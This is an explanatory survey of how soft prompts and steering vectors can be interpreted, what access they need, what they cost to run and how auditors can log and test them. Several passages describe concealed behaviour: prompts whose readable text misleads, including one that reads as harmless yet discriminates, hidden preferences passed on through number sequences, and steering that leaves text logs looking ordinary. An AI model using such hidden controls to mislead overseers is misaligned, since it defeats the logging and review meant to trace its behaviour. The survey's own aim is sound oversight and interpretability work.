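Sometimes the tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors don't help explain what the prompt does. In one test, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each to make a small model add or multiply numbers. The model got 86% to 100% of the answers right, but the nearest token to all 40 vectors was the same rare musical symbol.

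Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can also be thoroughly misleading. They trained soft prompts for GPT-2 Large with the loss

$$\ell(c) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert c - E(t)\rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(c)$ is the task loss, $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of a text $t$ chosen in advance, and $L$ is the number of vectors. The second term keeps the prompt close to the chosen text. They used five classification tasks and 62 texts that had nothing to do with them, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the nearest tokens overlapped with the chosen text by 94%, while accuracy was only about 1.4% lower than without the second term. One prompt that sorted news stories with 89% accuracy read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another, for rating movie reviews, read as a line of computer code.

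Prompts with the same nearest tokens can affect a model differently because each token is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors. If two tokens lie at 0 and 10 on a line, vectors at 1 and 4 are both nearest to the token at 0, but the model receives 1 or 4 and may respond differently. Khashabi and colleagues also trained prompts whose nearest tokens spelled out a correct description of the task. These prompts lost about as much accuracy as those that spelled out irrelevant text.

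Khashabi and colleagues trained their soft prompts to have misleading nearest tokens, so their result doesn't show that the nearest tokens of an ordinary soft prompt are meaningless. *Your Model Already Knows* also fitted soft prompts for detecting objects in images, then replaced each vector with its nearest token. On six of eight datasets, this kept about a third of the soft prompts' improvement. On the other two, the model did worse than with no learned prompt. The nearest tokens may therefore give the editor a few hints, but the editor can't rely on them to check a soft prompt from someone else. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a prompt for ranking résumés that reads as a harmless instruction but discriminates against a minority.

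### Asking the model what a word means

The effect of a vector depends on what the model's layers do with it, so the model itself may be a better source than the embedding table. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to describe the words it had learned, which they call self-verbalization. They then tested the descriptions with plug-in evaluation:

1. Ask Gemma what kind of answers the new word stands for. Include the request from training, "Give me a {new word} answer", so that the word has its usual effect.
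2. Write the first few words of the reply, such as "Ok, {new word} responses are characterized by", and let Gemma continue.
3. Repeat this with twelve different questions, and ask almost the same questions without the new word for comparison.
4. Have Gemini 2.5 Flash condense all the replies into one instruction.
5. Put this instruction in place of the new word, and measure how much of the gap between Gemma's default answers and the training answers it closes.

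They also asked Gemma for synonyms and tested each one by asking for "a {synonym} answer".

| Target | Learned word | Summarized description | Best synonym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
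| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the learned words on average, but they failed for "like", even though "use the word 'like' a lot" would be enough to describe that behavior. So a model can learn a behavior that has a simple description and still be unable to produce that description.

Even the 32% may not come from Gemma's descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often "like" appeared in Gemma's replies. The same could happen with the house style, because Gemma might write its replies about the learned word in that style. Gemini could then describe the style equally well from the articles themselves, so the editor should try showing it the articles as a control.

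Plug-in evaluation can also give an inaccurate description a high score, because it tests only what the description does when given to the model. For example, Gemini's summary included an instruction to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, so the summary would score well for wrong answers even if the learned word never led to such replies.

*Your Model Already Knows* includes a control that tests how much its descriptions depend on the soft prompt. A model described the objects to be detected in each training image, then condensed these descriptions into an instruction. When the model wrote the descriptions without a soft prompt, the instruction scored 12.2 on a 100-point scale of detection accuracy, compared with 10.8 for the plain names of the objects. With the soft prompt active, the score was 12.5. So 1.4 points of the 1.7-point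 gain came from having a model look at the examples and describe them. The soft prompt made the description better on ten datasets and worse on the other ten.

### "Lack" and other unexpected words

Hewitt and colleagues first noticed the odd effects of some synonyms in an informal test. They had trained a word for one-sentence answers, and Gemma's suggested synonyms included "absence", "no" and "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the learned word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms because models, unlike people, treat them as related in meaning.

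In hindsight, someone might take "a lack answer" to mean an answer that lacks most of the usual content. Strange phrasing alone doesn't explain the effect, because "record", which Gemma also suggested for one-sentence answers, closed none of the gap, while "statement" closed 86%.

Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the starting values. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these closed more than 5% of the gap. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer did produce some flattery, closing 25% of the gap for that target.

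*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two requirements for a readable version of a soft prompt. It should be faithful, meaning it reflects what the soft prompt does, and scrutable, meaning a person can make sense of it. The texts in Khashabi and colleagues' experiment are scrutable but not faithful. "Lack" is fairly faithful, but nobody reading it in a style guide would expect it to cut an article by more than half.

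### Training prompts that a model can describe

Some researchers have tried to make soft prompts describable from the start. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026) reports that models usually can't describe an ordinary soft prompt when asked what its instructions are. To find out why, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The token "dream", for example, activates features for sleep and for verbs. A soft prompt trained to produce answers in Spanish should activate features for Spanish, but it activated few features or none.

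The project solved this by training the soft prompt inside a short sentence, such as "Please §.", where § stands for the trained vectors. The soft prompt then activated features for Spanish, and when asked what it had been told, the model answered, "Please respond in Spanish." The proposed explanation is that the sentence keeps the activations close to those that ordinary language produces. A later write-up, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, describes training four vectors to match the effect of a known instruction on Gemma 3 4B. It counts a soft prompt as interpretable if the model can accurately describe the prompt's effect and the prompt activates the same features as the instruction.

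Context also mattered in the arithmetic test. When asked about the trained vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts, but when numbers followed the vectors, as in training, it often named the right operation. A prompt that works well isn't always easy to describe, though. The prompt for adding single digits gave the right answer 96% of the time, but the model misdescribed it more often than any other, as a request to continue a sequence.

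Speaking Spanish and adding numbers are easy to describe in a few words. The April 2026 project also tested a behavior that is harder to describe, by training a soft prompt to imitate a steering vector that makes a model dramatic, literary and inclined to play roles. When asked what the prompt meant, the model suggested writing like William S. Burroughs or J. G. Ballard, and sometimes named things that don't exist, such as a "Bijagalese windjammer". Many of the suggestions were apt, but none described the whole behavior. If the editor tried this with the house style, the model might similarly list authors and magazines that each resemble it in some way.

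### Searching for a description that fits the data

A model may give a different description each time, so the editor could collect many and keep the one that makes the articles most probable. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, built a search of this kind, called SALVE. They tested whether it could recover an instruction from examples that seem unrelated to it. To produce the examples, they told Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal, such as cats, then had it continue thousands of number sequences.

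SALVE first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the sequences. It then asks the model to repeat its instructions and builds a description one sentence at a time. In each round, it samples 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best partial descriptions, then keeps the four extended descriptions that make 256 of the examples most probable. The table gives averages over four animals, with five runs for each.

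| Prompt | Loss on new sequences | Runs that named the animal | Model's favorite animal is the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | | 98% |
| None | 0.523 | | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |

OPRO's proposer had to guess the instruction from the numbers, and it produced only general advice about continuing sequences. GCG, the token search, lowered the loss considerably, but its prompts were gibberish and hardly affected the model's favorite animal. SALVE did better because its suggestions came from vectors already fitted to the data. This is promising for the editor because it shows that a search can find a readable description even when nobody can see the pattern in the examples.

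The search had an advantage, though, because a readable instruction had generated the data, as in the evil twins experiment, and no other prompt could fit the data better on average. The magazine's articles didn't come from a prompt, so a low loss on them isn't the same evidence that a prompt describes them accurately.

Hu and colleagues also generated number sequences from models that a steering vector had biased toward an animal, a setup closer to the editor's situation. SALVE was much less reliable on these. In about a third of the runs, the search found a description that named the animal but returned a different one, possibly because a more general prompt fitted the numbers better. The best-fitting text may therefore omit what the editor wants to know. Descriptions can also contain invented details. One that SALVE recovered from data chosen to encourage flattery included disapproval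 of carbs.

Another approach is to train a model to translate soft prompts into text. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) trained soft prompts for 539 language tasks, then taught a copy of the same model to turn each one into the task's written instructions. Used as ordinary prompts, the translator's descriptions of new soft prompts kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance, measured by word overlap with the correct answers. An earlier method, from *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2025), inserts the soft prompt's activations into a second prompt that asks for a description, and its descriptions kept 13%.

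The 32% probably reflects the limits of instructions as much as those of the translator. The soft prompts scored about 0.7, while the real instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so even a perfect translation would have lost most of the performance. The translator also learned to state what a task is, not how the soft prompt gets the model to do it. Some of its descriptions were fluent but wrong. For example, it described a soft prompt for rating movie reviews as a way to tell invitations from requests to retweet.

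### What a steering vector reveals

A steering vector is a little easier to examine than a soft prompt. It has one direction and one coefficient, so the editor can strengthen, weaken or reverse it and watch how the drafts change. If the vector is a difference in means, the editor also knows which texts went into it. But the numbers don't show whether the direction represents dry humor, short sentences or both.

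Researchers can ask a model about a direction, much as they ask about a learned word. *Self-explaining SAE features* uses a prompt such as "What does X mean?" and replaces the activation at X with the direction, multiplied by a chosen scale. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues find such methods unreliable because the results depend heavily on the settings. They train a small adapter that rescales the vector and adds a fixed vector to it before it enters the model. In another version of this work, *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026), the model's first guess at a vector's topic was right 94% of the time with a trained adapter and 1% without one.

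Which model gives the explanation may also matter. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that, after training, models explained their own internal features better than other models did, including more capable ones. This is a reason for the editor to start with the model that uses the vector.

### How opacity changes the comparison

People often prefer prompting to steering because anyone can read a prompt and correct it. That is a good reason to use a style guide, but not an unreadable prompt such as a soft prompt or a string of gibberish. The choice between an unreadable prompt and a steering vector should depend only on performance, access and cost.

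If self-verbalization produces a readable description that works as well as the soft prompt's vectors, the editor can use the description and discard the vectors. The soft prompt was then a step in a search for a readable prompt, as it is in SALVE. The result would also show that the target could be described, even though nobody had managed it before.

If the description works less well than the soft prompt, part of the soft prompt's effect remains unexplained. Suppose the magazine's staff accept 10% of drafts with no learned prompt, 45% with the soft prompt and 25% with its description. The description then reproduces $(25-10)/(45-10)$, or about 43%, of the improvement. It may help colleagues decide what to look for in the drafts, but the soft prompt may also do things that the description leaves out.

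A true description can still score poorly, because a model may be unable to act on it, as happened with the soft prompts that copied the effects of reinforcement learning. In that case, the editor would have a reason to keep the vectors and use the description as documentation.

A soft prompt can work better on a new model than a written description of the prompt. *Your Model Already Knows* took soft prompts trained on one model and used them unchanged on a newer one, where they averaged 11.6 for object detection. Written descriptions of those prompts averaged 9.3, below the new model's 9.9 without any learned prompt.

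The same applies to steering vectors. If a model can describe one well enough for the description to replace it, the editor again has a readable prompt.

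## What access each method needs and what an auditor can check

The editor may be unable to use the control that scores best in tests, because some companies only let customers send text to a model and get text back. Several of the methods need access to the model's gradients, input vectors, or internal activations. Fitting a control can also require more access than running it.

| Method | Access needed to fit it | Access needed to run it |
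|---|---|---|
| Exemplars | None | Text interface |
| Readable prompt search | Text interface, plus token probabilities if likelihood is the score | Text interface |
| Gradient-guided token search | Gradients | Text interface |
| Soft prompt or learned word | Gradients | Input embeddings |
| Difference-in-means steering vector | Inner activations, to read | Inner activations, to change |
| Trained steering vector | Gradients and inner activations | Inner activations, to change |

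In practice, computing gradients requires a copy of the weights. Finding an unreadable text prompt may therefore require full access, but anyone can then paste it into an ordinary chat window. Someone could run the token search on an open model and use the resulting prompt on a closed one, although such prompts don't transfer reliably. Soft prompts and steering vectors work only if whoever runs the model accepts vectors, so a company can block both by not offering that feature. To block unreadable text prompts, it would have to inspect its customers' text.

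### What providers and serving software allow

Goedecke points out in a blog post that people who use a closed model through an API can't steer it because they have neither the weights nor the activations. For example, only OpenAI could find or offer steering vectors for GPT-5.5. API users can still fit a readable prompt, and Google Cloud's prompt optimizer needs only texts.

Token probabilities are harder to get. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only with the model's reasoning turned off, which GPT-6 Luna allows but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got probabilities from several GPT-5 models, though some settings caused server errors. These were the probabilities of tokens the model had just written, but the editor needs the probabilities of the magazine's own articles to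 score a prompt by likelihood. So with these models, the search has to score drafts by similarity or with a judge.

An editor who runs an open model can also use soft prompts. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, accepts them if the operator starts the server with a particular setting. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a soft prompt's vectors can sit between ordinary words in a chat message, so the editor could put a learned word into "Give me a … answer". The same page warns operators to enable the setting only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server.

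Steering requires additional software. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, report that standard vLLM can't read or change a model's inner activations, and they offer a plug-in that can. Another plug-in, *vLLM-Lens*, from a UK government code repository, lets each request carry its own steering vector and works inside Inspect, a framework for evaluating models. Its developers used it to run three lie detectors on the activations of Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under five minutes. They only read activations in this test, but it shows that outside evaluators can access the internals of very large models if the weights are open.

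A few websites have offered steering as a service. Neuronpedia, for example, accepts uploaded vectors, each with a model, a layer and a default strength. Such services may not last. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* describes the advantages of steering over prompting, but the company has deprecated its demo and API, according to a February 2026 notice at the top of the article.

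### Running costs

While a model writes, the server keeps the keys and values of every earlier token in a cache. In a model with 32 layers and keys and values of 4,096 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, a 100-token prompt takes up

$$100 \times 32 \times 2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 52 \text{ MB}.$$

The last column of the table shows the same calculation for models with smaller keys and values, such as Mistral 7B.

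| Control | Memory, width 4,096 | Memory, width 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 articles (20,000 tokens) | 10.5 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Style guide or gibberish prompt (100 tokens) | 52 MB | 13 MB |
| Soft prompt (20 vectors) | 10.5 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Steering vector | 8 KB | 8 KB |

The steering vector stays the same size because it has as many numbers as the residual stream, which is 4,096 wide in both cases.

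Requests that start with the same prompt can share one copy of its cache. If the server is generating 50 articles at once, the 100-token prompt still takes 52 MB, instead of the 2.6 GB that separate copies would take.

OpenAI passes some of the savings on to customers. On GPT-6.2 Sol, saving a prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal price of its tokens, and each later use costs 0.05 times the normal price. Sending the same 20,000 tokens of exemplars in ten requests therefore costs as much as 34,000 tokens at the normal price, instead of 200,000. Reordering the exemplars loses the discount, and the cached copy may expire after 30 minutes without use unless the customer pays more to keep it for 12 hours.

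A prefix must have at least 1,024 tokens to qualify for the discount, which can make a longer prompt cheaper than a short one. Ten requests with a 300-token style guide cost 3,000 tokens at the normal price. If the editor adds 724 tokens of exemplars, nearly two articles, the ten requests cost the equivalent of about 1,740 tokens. Lengthening a 100-token guide this way wouldn't save money, since ten uses cost just 1,000 tokens.

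In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) argues that low overhead is a poor reason to prefer steering, because prompts also add little overhead. His examples assume a model 4,096 numbers wide whose keys and values have only 64 numbers. If the keys and values had the full 4,096 numbers, a steering vector would be about 0.0004% of the size of the cache for a 4,096-token context, not the 0.02% he gives. A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of that cache at either width.

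The width matters more for the time it takes to compute each token. By Wu's formula, attending to 100 extra tokens in a 4,096-token context adds about 0.03% to the computation with a width of 64 and 1.0% with a width of 4,096. The formula leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer, and including it at a typical size lowers the 1.0% to about 0.5%. So the prompt adds more computation than Wu's examples suggest. His conclusion still holds for short prompts in long contexts, but not for 50 pasted articles, which would make up most of the context.

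Adding one vector at one layer should, by the same formula, take about 0.0001% more work. Measured slowdowns are far larger, because the serving software has to interrupt its usual routine to make the change. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured how many fewer tokens per second a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced when vLLM handled many requests together:

| Steering | Up to 128 tokens of output | Up to 2,048 tokens of output |
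|---|---:|---:|
| One vector, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector at each of 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at each of 28 layers | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Better software can remove most of this slowdown. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds steering into the fixed sequence of operations that the graphics processor runs for each token. Steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B this way increased the time per token by 1.2%, compared with 154% and 443% for two popular research tools, NNsight and TransformerLens. So steering can be slow in a research tool even when the method itself isn't.

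Steering can also prevent requests from sharing a cache. A vector added at layer 16 changes the keys and values in every later layer, so a steered request can't reuse an unsteered request's cache for any tokens the vector affected. *OrigaMI* doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached prefix. If the magazine uses one vector for news and another for essays, with the same long instructions for both, the server may have to process and store those instructions twice. Steering only the tokens after the shared instructions should avoid this.

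### Moving to a new model

Companies retire their models quickly. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027, less than 17 months after its November 2025 version. An editor who fits a prompt to such a model will soon have to move the prompt to another model.

A text prompt will run on the new model immediately, but it may not work as well. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables, and recommends asking for plain paragraphs if an application needs them. A style guide that never had to mention bullet points might now need to prohibit them. OpenAI also says the model is more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in files it reads, so a stray instruction that had no effect on the old model could start to change the articles.

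A soft prompt is tied more closely to its model. NVIDIA, whose serving software also accepts input vectors, requires them to come from the exact model the server is running. A soft prompt can't run on a new model whose embeddings have a different length. If the length is the same, the prompt will run without an error, but its vectors may have a different effect. This case is more dangerous because people may not notice the problem until the drafts get worse. Some soft prompts keep part of their benefit on a newer model, as in the object-detection experiment described earlier, so the old ones are worth testing before the editor trains new ones.

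Steering vectors depend on a layer and a coefficient as well as on the model's width. Layer 16 in a 32-layer model has no exact counterpart in a 48-layer model, and activations in the new model may be longer or shorter, so the old coefficient may be too weak or too strong. Ko and colleagues therefore treat their plug-in's configuration file as specific to one model. But a difference-in-means vector is easy to recompute. The editor runs the new model over the 50 articles and 50 neutral versions, about 40,000 tokens plus the outlines, then chooses a layer and coefficient.

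For any of these methods, the examples are the easiest part to move to another model. An editor who keeps the articles, outlines and held-out tests can fit a new control for each model and compare it with the old one. The editor has to do this less often with an open model, because they can keep using the old weights.

### Logging and version comparison

An auditor might be a colleague at the magazine, a customer or a regulator. Someone can record a control without being able to understand it, so the table separates five kinds of check.

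| Check | Readable prompt | Gibberish prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | Text | Text | File of numbers | File of numbers, layers, token positions and coefficient |
| Compare versions | Shows which instruction changed | Shows which tokens changed | Shows how far the numbers moved | Shows changes in direction and strength |
| Understand it by reading | Usually | No | No | No, but the source texts may help |
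| Switch it off | Yes, one line at a time if needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, or weaken it |
| Test its behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most language model logs record the input and output text, so they include any text prompt in full but not a steering vector. If someone steered a model while it wrote an article from an outline, an auditor reading the log would see an ordinary outline followed by an unusual article.

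To fill this gap, the operator has to log the settings with every request. In *vLLM Hook*, a configuration file lists the steering method, coefficient, layers and location of the vector, but any request can override these values, so saving the file once is not enough. Someone could also replace the vector without changing its file name. The operator can detect this by logging a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do.

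Soft prompts can also make logs less informative. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends sending vectors instead of text to keep sensitive words from reaching the server, which means the server's log won't contain them either. If the vectors are ordinary word embeddings, an auditor with the embedding table can look up the words, but trained vectors have no words to recover.

Customers of closed models can't log everything the model reads, even when they use only text. OpenAI places its own hidden system message before the customer's prompt, so an outside auditor sees only part of the input.

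Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened. *vLLM GitHub Development Updates* (February 2026) lists a request to add audit logs to vLLM because of this requirement. An amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A program that drafts magazine articles is unlikely to count as high-risk. In a high-risk system, a log of text alone wouldn't let anyone trace the effect of a steering vector.

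Ostermann and colleagues warn that steering makes it harder to tell what caused a model's behavior and who is responsible for it, because operators can apply it at runtime, without changing the model's weights. They also want developers to document which models support steering and at which layers.

Comparing two versions is easiest with text. OpenAI lets developers store a prompt under an identifier and a version number, so a log can show which version produced an article. If version 7 of the style guide has a new sentence about headlines, a colleague can find it in seconds and guess what it will do. The colleague can also find a changed token in a gibberish prompt, but can't guess its effect.

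A steering vector and its coefficient can both change without affecting the model. A vector of $(2, 0)$ with a coefficient of 0.5 adds $(1, 0)$ to the activations, and so does a vector of $(1, 0)$ with a coefficient of 1, so an auditor should compare the products. Cosine similarity alone isn't enough because it ignores length and would stay the same if someone doubled the coefficient. For soft prompts, even a small numerical difference may matter, since vectors with the same nearest tokens can make a model do very different tasks. The only reliable comparison is to run both versions on the same outlines.

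### Switching a control off and testing it

None of these controls changes the weights, so the operator can remove them and get the original model back. Blum and colleagues confirmed this for their software, which produced exactly the same tokens as standard vLLM when no steering was active. The software can also switch a steering vector on or off in microseconds, or apply it to only some of the requests in a batch. Without a feature like this, the operator might have to restart the server, which took 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and interrupted every article in progress.

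Steering can still affect the rest of an article after it is switched off halfway through. The steered sentences remain in the text, and later tokens attend to cached keys and values that the vector altered. To see what the model would have written without the vector, an auditor has to restart the article with steering off and an empty cache.

If invented quotations start appearing in articles, colleagues who use a readable prompt can delete just the line that asks for lively dialogue and see whether the problem stops.

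An auditor can test any control's behavior with only a set of outlines and a way to get drafts with the control on and off. On GPT-6 models with reasoning turned on, developers can't lower the temperature, which sets how random the output is. Two drafts from the same outline may then differ by chance, so the auditor should collect several drafts with the control on and several with it off before attributing a difference to the control.

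These tests can miss rare failures. If a control put a false claim into 1% of articles, an auditor who checked 300 random drafts would have about a 5% chance of finding none. A control that fails only on one subject could pass any number of tests on other subjects. The auditor might notice a suspicious instruction in a readable prompt and write outlines to test it, but would have to guess which subjects to try with a gibberish prompt, a soft prompt or a steering vector. The examples used for fitting are a good place to start, so the operator should keep them with the control.
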